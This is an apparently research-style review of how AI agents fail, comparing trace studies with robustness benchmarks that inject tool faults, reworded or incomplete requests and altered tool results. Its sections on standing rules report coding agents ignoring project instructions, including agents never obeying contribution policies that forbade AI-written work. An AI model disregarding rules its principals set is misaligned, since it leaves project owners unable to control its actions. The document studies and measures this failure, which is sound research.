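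**Environmental change** is not the most common cause of failure in any of the main sets of traces. Even in Magentic-One, where websites and safety policies often blocked the agents, misread output caused more failures. External faults are the most common cause in Li and colleagues' GitHub reports, well ahead of the agent's misuse of tools (14.9%), but they include services that were unavailable as well as ones that had changed.

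**Coordination breakdown** comes closest to being the leading cause in debates between agents. In roughly a third of failed debates, at least one agent had the right answer at the start, but the group did not use it. Liu ranks loss of information between agents first in ordinary multi-agent systems too, at 31.2% of silent failures. However, the paper promotes a product designed to prevent such failures, and its five categories do not cover an agent that misreads a tool's output.

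**Lost context** is not the most common cause of failure in any of the studies. Its highest recorded share is 24% of traces, in the ITBench runs with GPT-OSS-120B, where mismatches between reasoning and action were about four times as common.

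## What do robustness suites perturb, and what do they find?

In a robustness suite, researchers choose the disturbance themselves, so they don't have to infer it from a trace. In each of five recent suites, some small changes cause large losses, but the harmful changes differ from suite to suite. Tool errors and reformatted data hardly harm most agents in one suite, while altered tool results cut success by more than half in another.

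### One change at a time

The basic test runs a set of tasks in their original, "clean" form, changes one thing, runs them again and compares the results. If C is the share of clean tasks an agent completes and P is the share of changed ones, researchers may report the loss as C − P, in percentage points, or as (C − P) / C, the relative loss. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio that cannot exceed 1:

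R = min(P / C, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% and one that falls from 40% to 20% both lose 20 points, but the first loses 25% of its original score (R = 0.75) and the second loses 50% (R = 0.5).

Comparing one perturbed run with one unperturbed run shows little because, as with replayed runs, outcomes also vary by chance. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often fail tasks they can solve, even with identical inputs.

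Robustness suites make three broad kinds of changes. Suppose a customer gives a shop's agent a clear request to cancel the order for the green jacket.

- A metamorphic test changes something that should not affect the right outcome. The customer might write "pls cancel my green jacket order thx". The idea comes from software testing, where testers who cannot say what a program should output can still check that equivalent inputs give equivalent results.
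- An injected fault makes a tool fail. The order lookup might time out, in which case the agent should usually try again.
- Altered information changes what the agent has to work with. The lookup might return both orders without their colours, or with the colours swapped. The agent then has to notice the problem, and it may have to ask the customer because the right answer is no longer in the data.

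### Setting the level of rewording and faults

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines metamorphic tests with faults and gives each a numerical level. The perturbation level, ε, is a weighted sum of the rewordings applied to a request:

ε = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[MRᵢ applied]

MRᵢ is one type of rewording (a "metamorphic relation"), wᵢ is its weight, and the bracketed term is 1 if the request includes that rewording and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, requests at ε = 0.1 contain synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions. Requests at ε = 0.2 also contain irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections made partway through. The formal definition includes paraphrases and corrections only at 0.3, so the ε values are better treated as labels than as measurements.

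The fault intensity, λ, sets the probability that any one tool call fails:

P(fault | tool call) = f(λ)

The function f depends on the chosen fault profile. At λ = 0.2, f gives each call a 17.5% chance of a fault, so an agent that makes five calls meets at least one fault in about 62% of runs (1 − 0.825⁵). The faults include timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), incomplete responses, changed data formats and outdated data. An agent's overall score, R(k, ε, λ), is the average probability that it completes a task in all k attempts at levels ε and λ.

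Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell by a similar amount.

In separate tests of each fault type, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by only four runs.

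The suite also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

### Rewording in open-ended tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had already passed an outside check, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The three kinds of perturbation were tool faults, changes to the environment (such as renamed data fields and different date formats) and rewordings in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

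Most models scored close to 1 for both faults and environment changes, especially on τ-bench. Results varied much more with rewording. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

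Some of the drop may instead come from the rewordings, which GPT-4o wrote. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings could presumably lose information, and GAIA accepts only answers that match the key apart from minor formatting. The test would then measure the effect of altered information as well as sensitivity to style.

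### Changes sorted by the parts of a decision

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies its perturbations using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. In this model, the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation, chooses an available action, and earns a reward that depends on the state and the action. A transition rule then determines the next state. Each of these parts can differ between a benchmark and real use.

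| Part | What the suite changes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos or paraphrases in the request, or paraphrased tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or with a similar function | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | An error message in response to the first tool call | About 30 points |
| Reward | Misleading signs of which tool is cheaper or faster | About 40 points |

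The suite applies 22 types of change to 199 tasks from five older benchmarks, producing 3,522 altered versions. Most of the 21 models are small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but OpenAI's o4-mini shows the same pattern, losing 5, 16, 28 and 33 points. The small loss from rewording fits the explanation based on open-ended tasks, since these agents choose from only a few tools and need just one correct call.

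The two largest losses are partly due to how the tests work. Many of the reward tests add a condition to the request, such as a wish for the cheapest option, and a second tool alongside the right one, so the agent must make a comparison that the clean task did not require. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested it was cheap even though its description listed a higher cost. That is a real weakness, but part of the 40-point loss comes from making the task harder.

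In the transition tests, every first call fails, and the agent passes only if it makes the correct call on its next turn. The errors include invalid or expired credentials and too many requests, and an immediate retry is a poor response to either. An agent that told the user about the problem would score zero, although many developers would prefer that response. For one small model, 47% of the failures contained no second call, often because the model suggested trying again later.

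Larger models were not reliably more robust. Error messages lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29.3. Training on altered tasks helped more. Zhou and colleagues retrained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples with changed observations, actions and rewards. Its score fell by 33 points in the reward tests, compared with 45 for a version trained on clean examples. Error messages lowered its score by 23 points, compared with 32 for the other version, even though its training included no error messages. The retrained model gave up less often, which raises scores on these tests.

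### When information is wrong or missing

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports the steepest losses from perturbed tool results. Its four families of perturbations follow the stages of a tool call. The table gives the average success rate of seven models under perturbation, compared with 97.9% on the clean tasks.

| Family | What the suite changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Tools have unfamiliar names, vaguer descriptions or confusingly similar neighbours | 91.8% |
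| User intent | The request is indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory | 77.3% |
| Runtime environment | The tool is unavailable, gives conflicting results or reports its failure badly | 68.8% |
| Tool output | The result has renamed, missing, wrong or competing content | 45.5% |

The suite's 15,456 single-family cases come from only 48 tasks. The families divide into 14 types of change, each with three levels of severity, which gives 2,016 altered cases per model. Zheng and colleagues store the 48 clean results once for each family, which adds 192 clean cases per model. The total is 2,208 cases per model, or 15,456 across seven models.

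Missing content was by far the hardest type, with a success rate of 14.2%. Some of these cases may be impossible. An annotator checked 60 of them and judged that the original answer was at least partly recoverable from the altered result in 68.3%, but in only 35% of the most severe ones. Every model failed the same 47 of the 48 most severe cases. The scoring requires the original answer, so a model that correctly reported missing data would still fail. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks, which seems right for the mild cases but doubtful for the severe ones. Without this type, average success with altered outputs would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four families.

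They also applied some changes in pairs. At medium severity, agents succeeded in 44.8% of cases, compared with 62.1% for the harder change of each pair on its own. At high severity, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. The paper describes these drops as negative interactions between the changes, but two changes that caused failures independently would also lower success more together than either does alone. Under independence, the published averages imply success rates of roughly 55% at medium severity and 21% at high severity, so only the medium result suggests much of an interaction.

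Each of these cases involves a single tool call. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer tasks and more recent models. It makes information missing, redundant or incorrect in one of four places, giving 12 families of perturbations: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, and the description of the tools. One language model proposes each change, and another checks that the change affects only one of the four places and leaves the task solvable. If a necessary detail is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user for it.

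Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers work across several software applications. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

Losses varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, Kimi K3 lost 2.5% of its clean score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. Stronger models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant. Results for individual models on Toolathlon deserve little weight, because each clean task ran only once and some models solved very few. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the 25 clean tasks, so one more or fewer success would change its relative loss considerably.

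The most harmful type of change also varied by benchmark. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, changes to written procedures were most harmful on APEX-Agents, while missing details in the user's request were most harmful on Toolathlon.

Success rates don't measure the extra tokens an agent may use to succeed when information is altered. Successful runs by Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for most of the increase.

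### Announced errors and silent ones

The near-perfect scores under tool faults in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues seem to conflict with the 45.5% score for altered outputs in ToolRobustBench. The choice of models does not explain the difference. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored only 48% and 42% with altered outputs, and the Princeton study also included several older models that should be weaker.

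A better explanation is that the Princeton agents rarely met a fault. The protocol triggers one in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiments followed this code, about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. An agent that made ten calls would receive at least one fault in about 19% of runs, so R would be about 0.81 even if every fault it received ruined the run. The agent would receive at least one in 85% of runs at Gupta's rate of 17.5% per call, and it receives one in every run in AgentRobustBench.

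The kind of fault also differs. In the Princeton study, 90% of the faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which come with an error message. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which would reach the agent in about 0.2% of calls. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how agents handle missing data that arrives without a warning, and its faults never include plausible but wrong values.

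Other results suggest that silent errors are harder to handle. One type of runtime problem in ToolRobustBench gives the agent stale or conflicting results from several attempts. The success rate for this type was 46.9%, close to the rate for altered outputs. For the other two runtime types, unavailable tools and poor failure reports, the success rate was about 80%, as inferred from the published averages. The same models did all of these tasks, so this comparison is fairer than one between suites.

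Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High. Giving a tool a false description lowered success by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. They point out that a tool with a false description still runs without an error, so nothing alerts the agent. However, the samples are small, with a net loss of four successes in 19 cases for false descriptions, one in 19 for removed tools, and one in 23 for fake tools.

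They also read the traces of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task whose clean version it had solved. In 27, the agent never expressed doubt about its information or its answer. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. The agent did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that something had altered its input. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a problem and recovered, so it cannot show how often agents notice such problems.

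Whether an error is silent does not fully explain how much harm it does, though. The 30-point loss in AgentRobustBench comes entirely from announced errors, although the benchmark's scoring inflates that figure. In Gupta's tests, incomplete responses did less harm than rate limits, but the difference was again only a few runs.

Most models handle the unannounced environment changes in the Princeton study, which rename fields, reformat dates and wrap a response in an extra layer. But when Zheng and colleagues renamed, reordered or nested the fields of a result, the success rate fell to 46.0%.

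The tasks probably account for much of this last difference. A τ-bench agent can query the database again or ask the customer a question, and it passes if the final booking is right. A ToolRobustBench agent must recover the exact original answer from one altered result. ToolRobustBench's changes may also be harsher, since each type has a severe version that often combines several alterations.

The two studies are compatible. Agents handle occasional, visible faults well, and they can usually work with reformatted data when the content is intact and they have a chance to check it. They do much worse when they have only one result to work from and its content is missing, wrong or hard to find. These suites don't show how much of the gap comes from the lack of a warning. A direct test would run the same task twice with the same value removed, once with an error message and once without.

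### What the suites leave out

Rabanser and colleagues warn that their near-perfect scores cover only a small part of what can change around a working agent. They did not test schema migrations (reorganisations of a database's tables or fields), new versions of a tool's interface or changes in document layout. They want benchmarks to generate such changes automatically and retest agents at intervals.

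Two other suites list "schema drift" among their faults, but neither tests how an agent adapts to a lasting change. In ReliabilityBench, schema drift makes up 15% of the faults at λ = 0.2, or about 2.6% of tool calls, and the paper reports no separate result for it. In AgentRobustBench, it is an error message that a response did not match the expected format, and the agent passes by making the same correct call again. After a real schema change, the same call would keep failing until somebody corrected it.

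The renamed parameters in the Princeton study are also easier to handle than an unannounced update, which can leave an agent with an old description of a changed tool. In the study, the agent reads a description that already contains the new names, and the testing software translates its calls back to the old ones. AgentPerturb comes closer to an unannounced update by changing a function's name in the description while leaving the tool itself unchanged.

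The suites also mostly leave out problems that develop over long runs. Zheng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues each test a single tool call or turn, so they cannot show how an early error affects later steps. Zheng and colleagues also note that their simulated tools lack the logins, rate limits and lasting effects of real services. Xu and colleagues use long tasks but apply only one change at a time. Their Toolathlon results cover only the 25 of 79 tasks for which all runs finished within their computing budget, so tasks that needed unusually long runs may be underrepresented.

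The harness may also affect the results. Xu and colleagues use the same harness for every task, and Rabanser and colleagues use one for each benchmark. A harness that automatically retries failed calls could hide most timeouts from the model, and one that shortens tool results could remove a field the agent needs.

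## Do the tested perturbations match the recorded causes?

The tested perturbations only partly match the recorded causes. The five suites mostly introduce tool errors, reworded requests and altered results, while the most common recorded causes are mistakes that agents make even when the request is clear and the tools work. In the table, a cause is "directly tested" if a suite creates it, and "partly tested" if a suite creates only one form of it or creates a situation that makes it more likely.

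| Recorded cause | Closest perturbation in the five suites | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of a tool or service | Timeouts, server errors, unavailable tools | Directly tested |
| Lasting change to a tool or data source | Renamed fields, tool descriptions that no longer match the tool | Partly tested |
| Underspecified instruction | Details missing from the request | Directly tested, in two suites |
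| Misread intent | Rewording, indirect or distracting requests | Partly tested |
| Lost context | Details missing from notes carried over from earlier work | Partly tested |
| Clear instruction not followed | Irrelevant or incorrect written procedures | Partly tested |
| Tool output misread | Results with renamed, missing or wrong content | Partly tested |
| Results not checked | Wrong values that arrive without a warning | Partly tested |
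| Coordination breakdown | None | Untested |

Rewording a request does not test underspecification, because the reworded request still contains everything the agent needs. An agent could handle every phrasing of "cancel the green jacket order" and still cancel the wrong jacket when the customer leaves out the colour.

The test for lost context has a similar gap. In one finance task, Xu and colleagues delete a company's valuation multiple from the agent's carried-over notes, so the agent has to ask for it. This shows how the agent handles missing information, but not how often it overlooks information it still has.

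Perturbations that alter tool results come close to testing the most common error in *AgentRx*, misreading a tool's output. But in the recorded cases, the tool had usually returned a correct result. Robustness scores compare an agent's performance on perturbed tasks with its performance on unperturbed ones. An agent that often misreads ordinary results will do badly on both, so it could still get a perfect robustness score.

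### Exposure and failure rate

Timeouts and other outages account for a small share of failures in most trace studies, yet every suite includes some kind of tool error. To judge whether that is a mistake, it helps to separate two quantities. If c stands for one of several mutually exclusive conditions that a run can meet, then

P(failure) = Σ_c P(c) × P(failure | c)

Perturbation suites estimate P(failure | c), how often an agent fails when condition c occurs. Trace studies count failures, which also depend on the agent's exposure, P(c), or how often the condition occurs.

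Suppose that the online shop's agent handles 1,000 requests (the numbers are invented).

| Condition | Requests | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, working tools | 840 | 5% | 42 |
| Vague request | 120 | 30% | 36 |
| Incomplete or misleading tool result | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Outage | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

A test suite would correctly show that outages are the most harmful condition, and a trace study would correctly show that they are the least common source of failure. The shop would gain more by improving how the agent handles vague requests than how it handles outages, although about six of the 36 failures on vague requests would have happened anyway, at the 5% rate for ordinary requests.

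Nobody seems to have measured well how often agents in use encounter the tested perturbations. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for instance, rejects tool calls at random at rates the testers chose, 10% or 30%.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to base a test on real faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The team used a language model to classify 57,240 GitHub discussions about MCP tools, then injected faults in the proportions it found. Explicit error messages made up 71.2% of the faults, wrong results without a warning 19.1%, and delays or missing responses only 9.7%. In 91.3% of cases the fault was permanent, so repeating the call, which AgentRobustBench rewards, would not help.

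With this mix of faults, the average score of two open-weight models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was no more robust than the smaller one. But Iannillo and colleagues note that their proportions describe reported faults, not how often tools fail in operation. As in other issue-tracker data, lasting faults are probably over-represented. The injected faults also reached 88% of runs, surely far more than in normal use.

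### The case for testing rare faults

One defence of the suites is that rare faults can do more damage than common ones. If a failure after a vague request costs the shop £5, and a failure during an outage leads to a second refund costing £60, the 36 vague-request failures cost £180 and the seven outage failures £420. Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety measure, which is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does. They keep this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and fails catastrophically in the other 1%. Potential damage is a good reason to test rare faults only if the test measures it, and most of the perturbation results record only whether the agent completed the task.

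A small share of failures may also mean that agents already handle a fault well. If outages affected 70 of the shop's requests and the agent failed on 10% of them, a trace study would still count seven failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from most tool errors in ServiceNow, which fits this explanation. Researchers would have to count faults in successful runs too to distinguish rare faults from well-handled ones. The small shares may also be too low because some studies exclude runs that crashed.

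Finally, a stress test doesn't have to match how often failures occur in real use. Gupta borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a working service to see whether the rest keeps running. At the shop's outage rate, a tester who waited for outages would need 1,000 requests to see ten.

That justifies testing each fault often, but not averaging the results as if every fault were equally common. The shop's agent has an average failure rate of 39% over the four conditions. Suppose a second agent fails on 5% of ordinary requests, 45% of vague ones, 30% of those with bad tool results and 20% of those during outages. Its average is 25%, so it looks much more robust. But in the shop it would fail on 107 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 100 for the original agent.

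### Requests with something missing

Other benchmarks test underspecified requests more thoroughly than the five suites. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, they succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

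| Unclear part of the task | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints. The zero arose because the scoring still enforced restrictions that the instructions no longer mentioned. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that agents rarely respect limits they haven't been told about.

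Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked for a missing goal usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The success rate rose to 36.6% for tasks with missing goals, above the 31.6% for ambiguous goals, but only to 3.2% for tasks with missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about them.

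In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks in three benchmarks, kept 285 altered versions, and let agents question a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, five models solved 87% to 100% of the original tasks within three attempts, but only 39% to 47% of the altered ones. Access to the user raised success by 21 to 32 percentage points. The size of the initial drop partly reflects the study's design, because the team chose half of these altered versions from those that agents had always failed in trials.

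The models differed in how often they asked questions. On software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An LLM judge rated some of GPT-5.2's questions unnecessary in 38% of the runs in which the model asked any.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

A user may supply all the details of a task over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In a maths problem about snowballs, for example, the first message asks how long the preparations will take, and later messages give how fast the snowballs are made, how many are needed and how fast they melt.

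As a control, the models also received all the pieces at once in a list. They kept 95.1% of their original score with the list but lost an average of 39% when the pieces arrived separately, so the loss came mostly from the timing of the information rather than the rewording. Scores fell this much even though a conversation counted as a success if any of the model's attempts was correct.

The 15 models lost some ability, but mostly they became less consistent. Their scores in the best tenth of repeated conversations fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst conversations more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on the wrong answer.

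Forgetting seems to explain only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list and 59.1 with separate messages. When the user repeated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6. That message gave the model the same information as the list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come largely from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

These chatbots were based on models that are now old, but the problem persists. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses for all five models it covers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds losses in systems that look up documents, where splitting a question also changes which documents they find.

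Coding agents also solve fewer tasks when they receive the requirements gradually. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapted 75 programming tasks so that a simulated developer starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements. It modelled the developer on the terse, demanding users common in SWE-chat. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7% with the simulated developer, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

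GPT-5.5 also labelled 287 of the failed runs, so this is one of the few tests whose failures can be compared with those from real sessions. About a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements, about a third for technical bugs, and about 14% for misinterpretations. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of real episodes to lost context. However, the "forgotten requirement" label also covers requirements that the agent ignored, so it combines two causes that Tang and colleagues separate. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned, which was not the agent's fault.

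*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turned 500 real software problems into conversations that begin with a short, incomplete request. Agents solved between 23.2% and 58.8% of the problems, depending on the model and the harness. On a sample of 50 problems, success fell by 10 to 28 percentage points when the user stopped replying after the first message. With the standard OpenHands harness, agents rarely asked for information and solved an average of 32.9% of problems. With a harness whose instructions had them list what they still needed to know, the average rose to 46.9%.

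### Standing rules

Disregarded instructions are the most common cause of failure in the coding sessions, but the five suites barely test them. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 to 35 rules per task, placed in project files, tool descriptions and other sources that agents read. Twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, though they would have done some of what the rules required without being told. Every model did worse on rules that went against the models' usual habits, by an average of 5.8 points. A language model helped judge most of the results.

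Compliance may also decline as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), each additional function an agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of following a simple rule. The decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three tasks that could show it. If it were steady, an agent that began with 90% compliance would fall to about 84% after ten functions.

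Sometimes agents do not read the rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) covers open-source projects that restrict contributions written by AI. Without reminders, four agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, and none of the agents ever obeyed a rule to refuse the work or hand it over. Three of the four still never refused when the prompt quoted the prohibition, so not knowing the rule does not fully explain the failures. Automatic checks may work better than reminders. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a system that turned written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

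### Messages between agents

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested multi-agent systems by dropping, delaying or corrupting messages between agents. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent could still read the rest and carry on.

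How the agents were arranged mattered far more than which model they used. With faulty messages, "flat" systems succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with about 3% for sequential and hierarchical ones. Most of the advantage came when one agent handed its evidence to the one making the final check or decision. In flat systems, the evidence could often still reach that agent by another route.

These faults come from the communication system, whereas in MAST the agents themselves withhold or ignore information. An agent that receives an incomplete message faces much the same problem in both cases, so the results help to show how much harm withheld information does, but not how often agents withhold it. Tests of other coordination failures are at an early stage. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disturb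 messages, model calls and tool calls, but leaves coordination and memory faults for later work.

### Do test scores predict failures in use?

No published study appears to check whether agents with better perturbation scores fail less often in real use. *AgentPulse* (2026) comes closest to linking test results with deployment, but it measures popularity, and a popular agent may still fail often. Across 50 agents, a combination of benchmark scores and public sentiment had a correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars and 0.44 with installations.

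Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well agents handle unclear tasks. In Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench, the two GPT models did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five when something was unclear.

For standing rules, the test scores can at least be compared with a field measurement. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checks 2,053 instructions from project files against the changes that coding agents made in public repositories. Average compliance was 59.8%, lower than any model's score in Harness-IF, and agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. The lower figure is consistent with tests overstating compliance, but the rules, agents and counting methods all differ. A proper check would follow the same agents from the test into use and record the conditions they met in both successful and failed runs. Researchers could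 then put the test results and the recorded conditions into the formula and compare the predicted failure rate with the real one.
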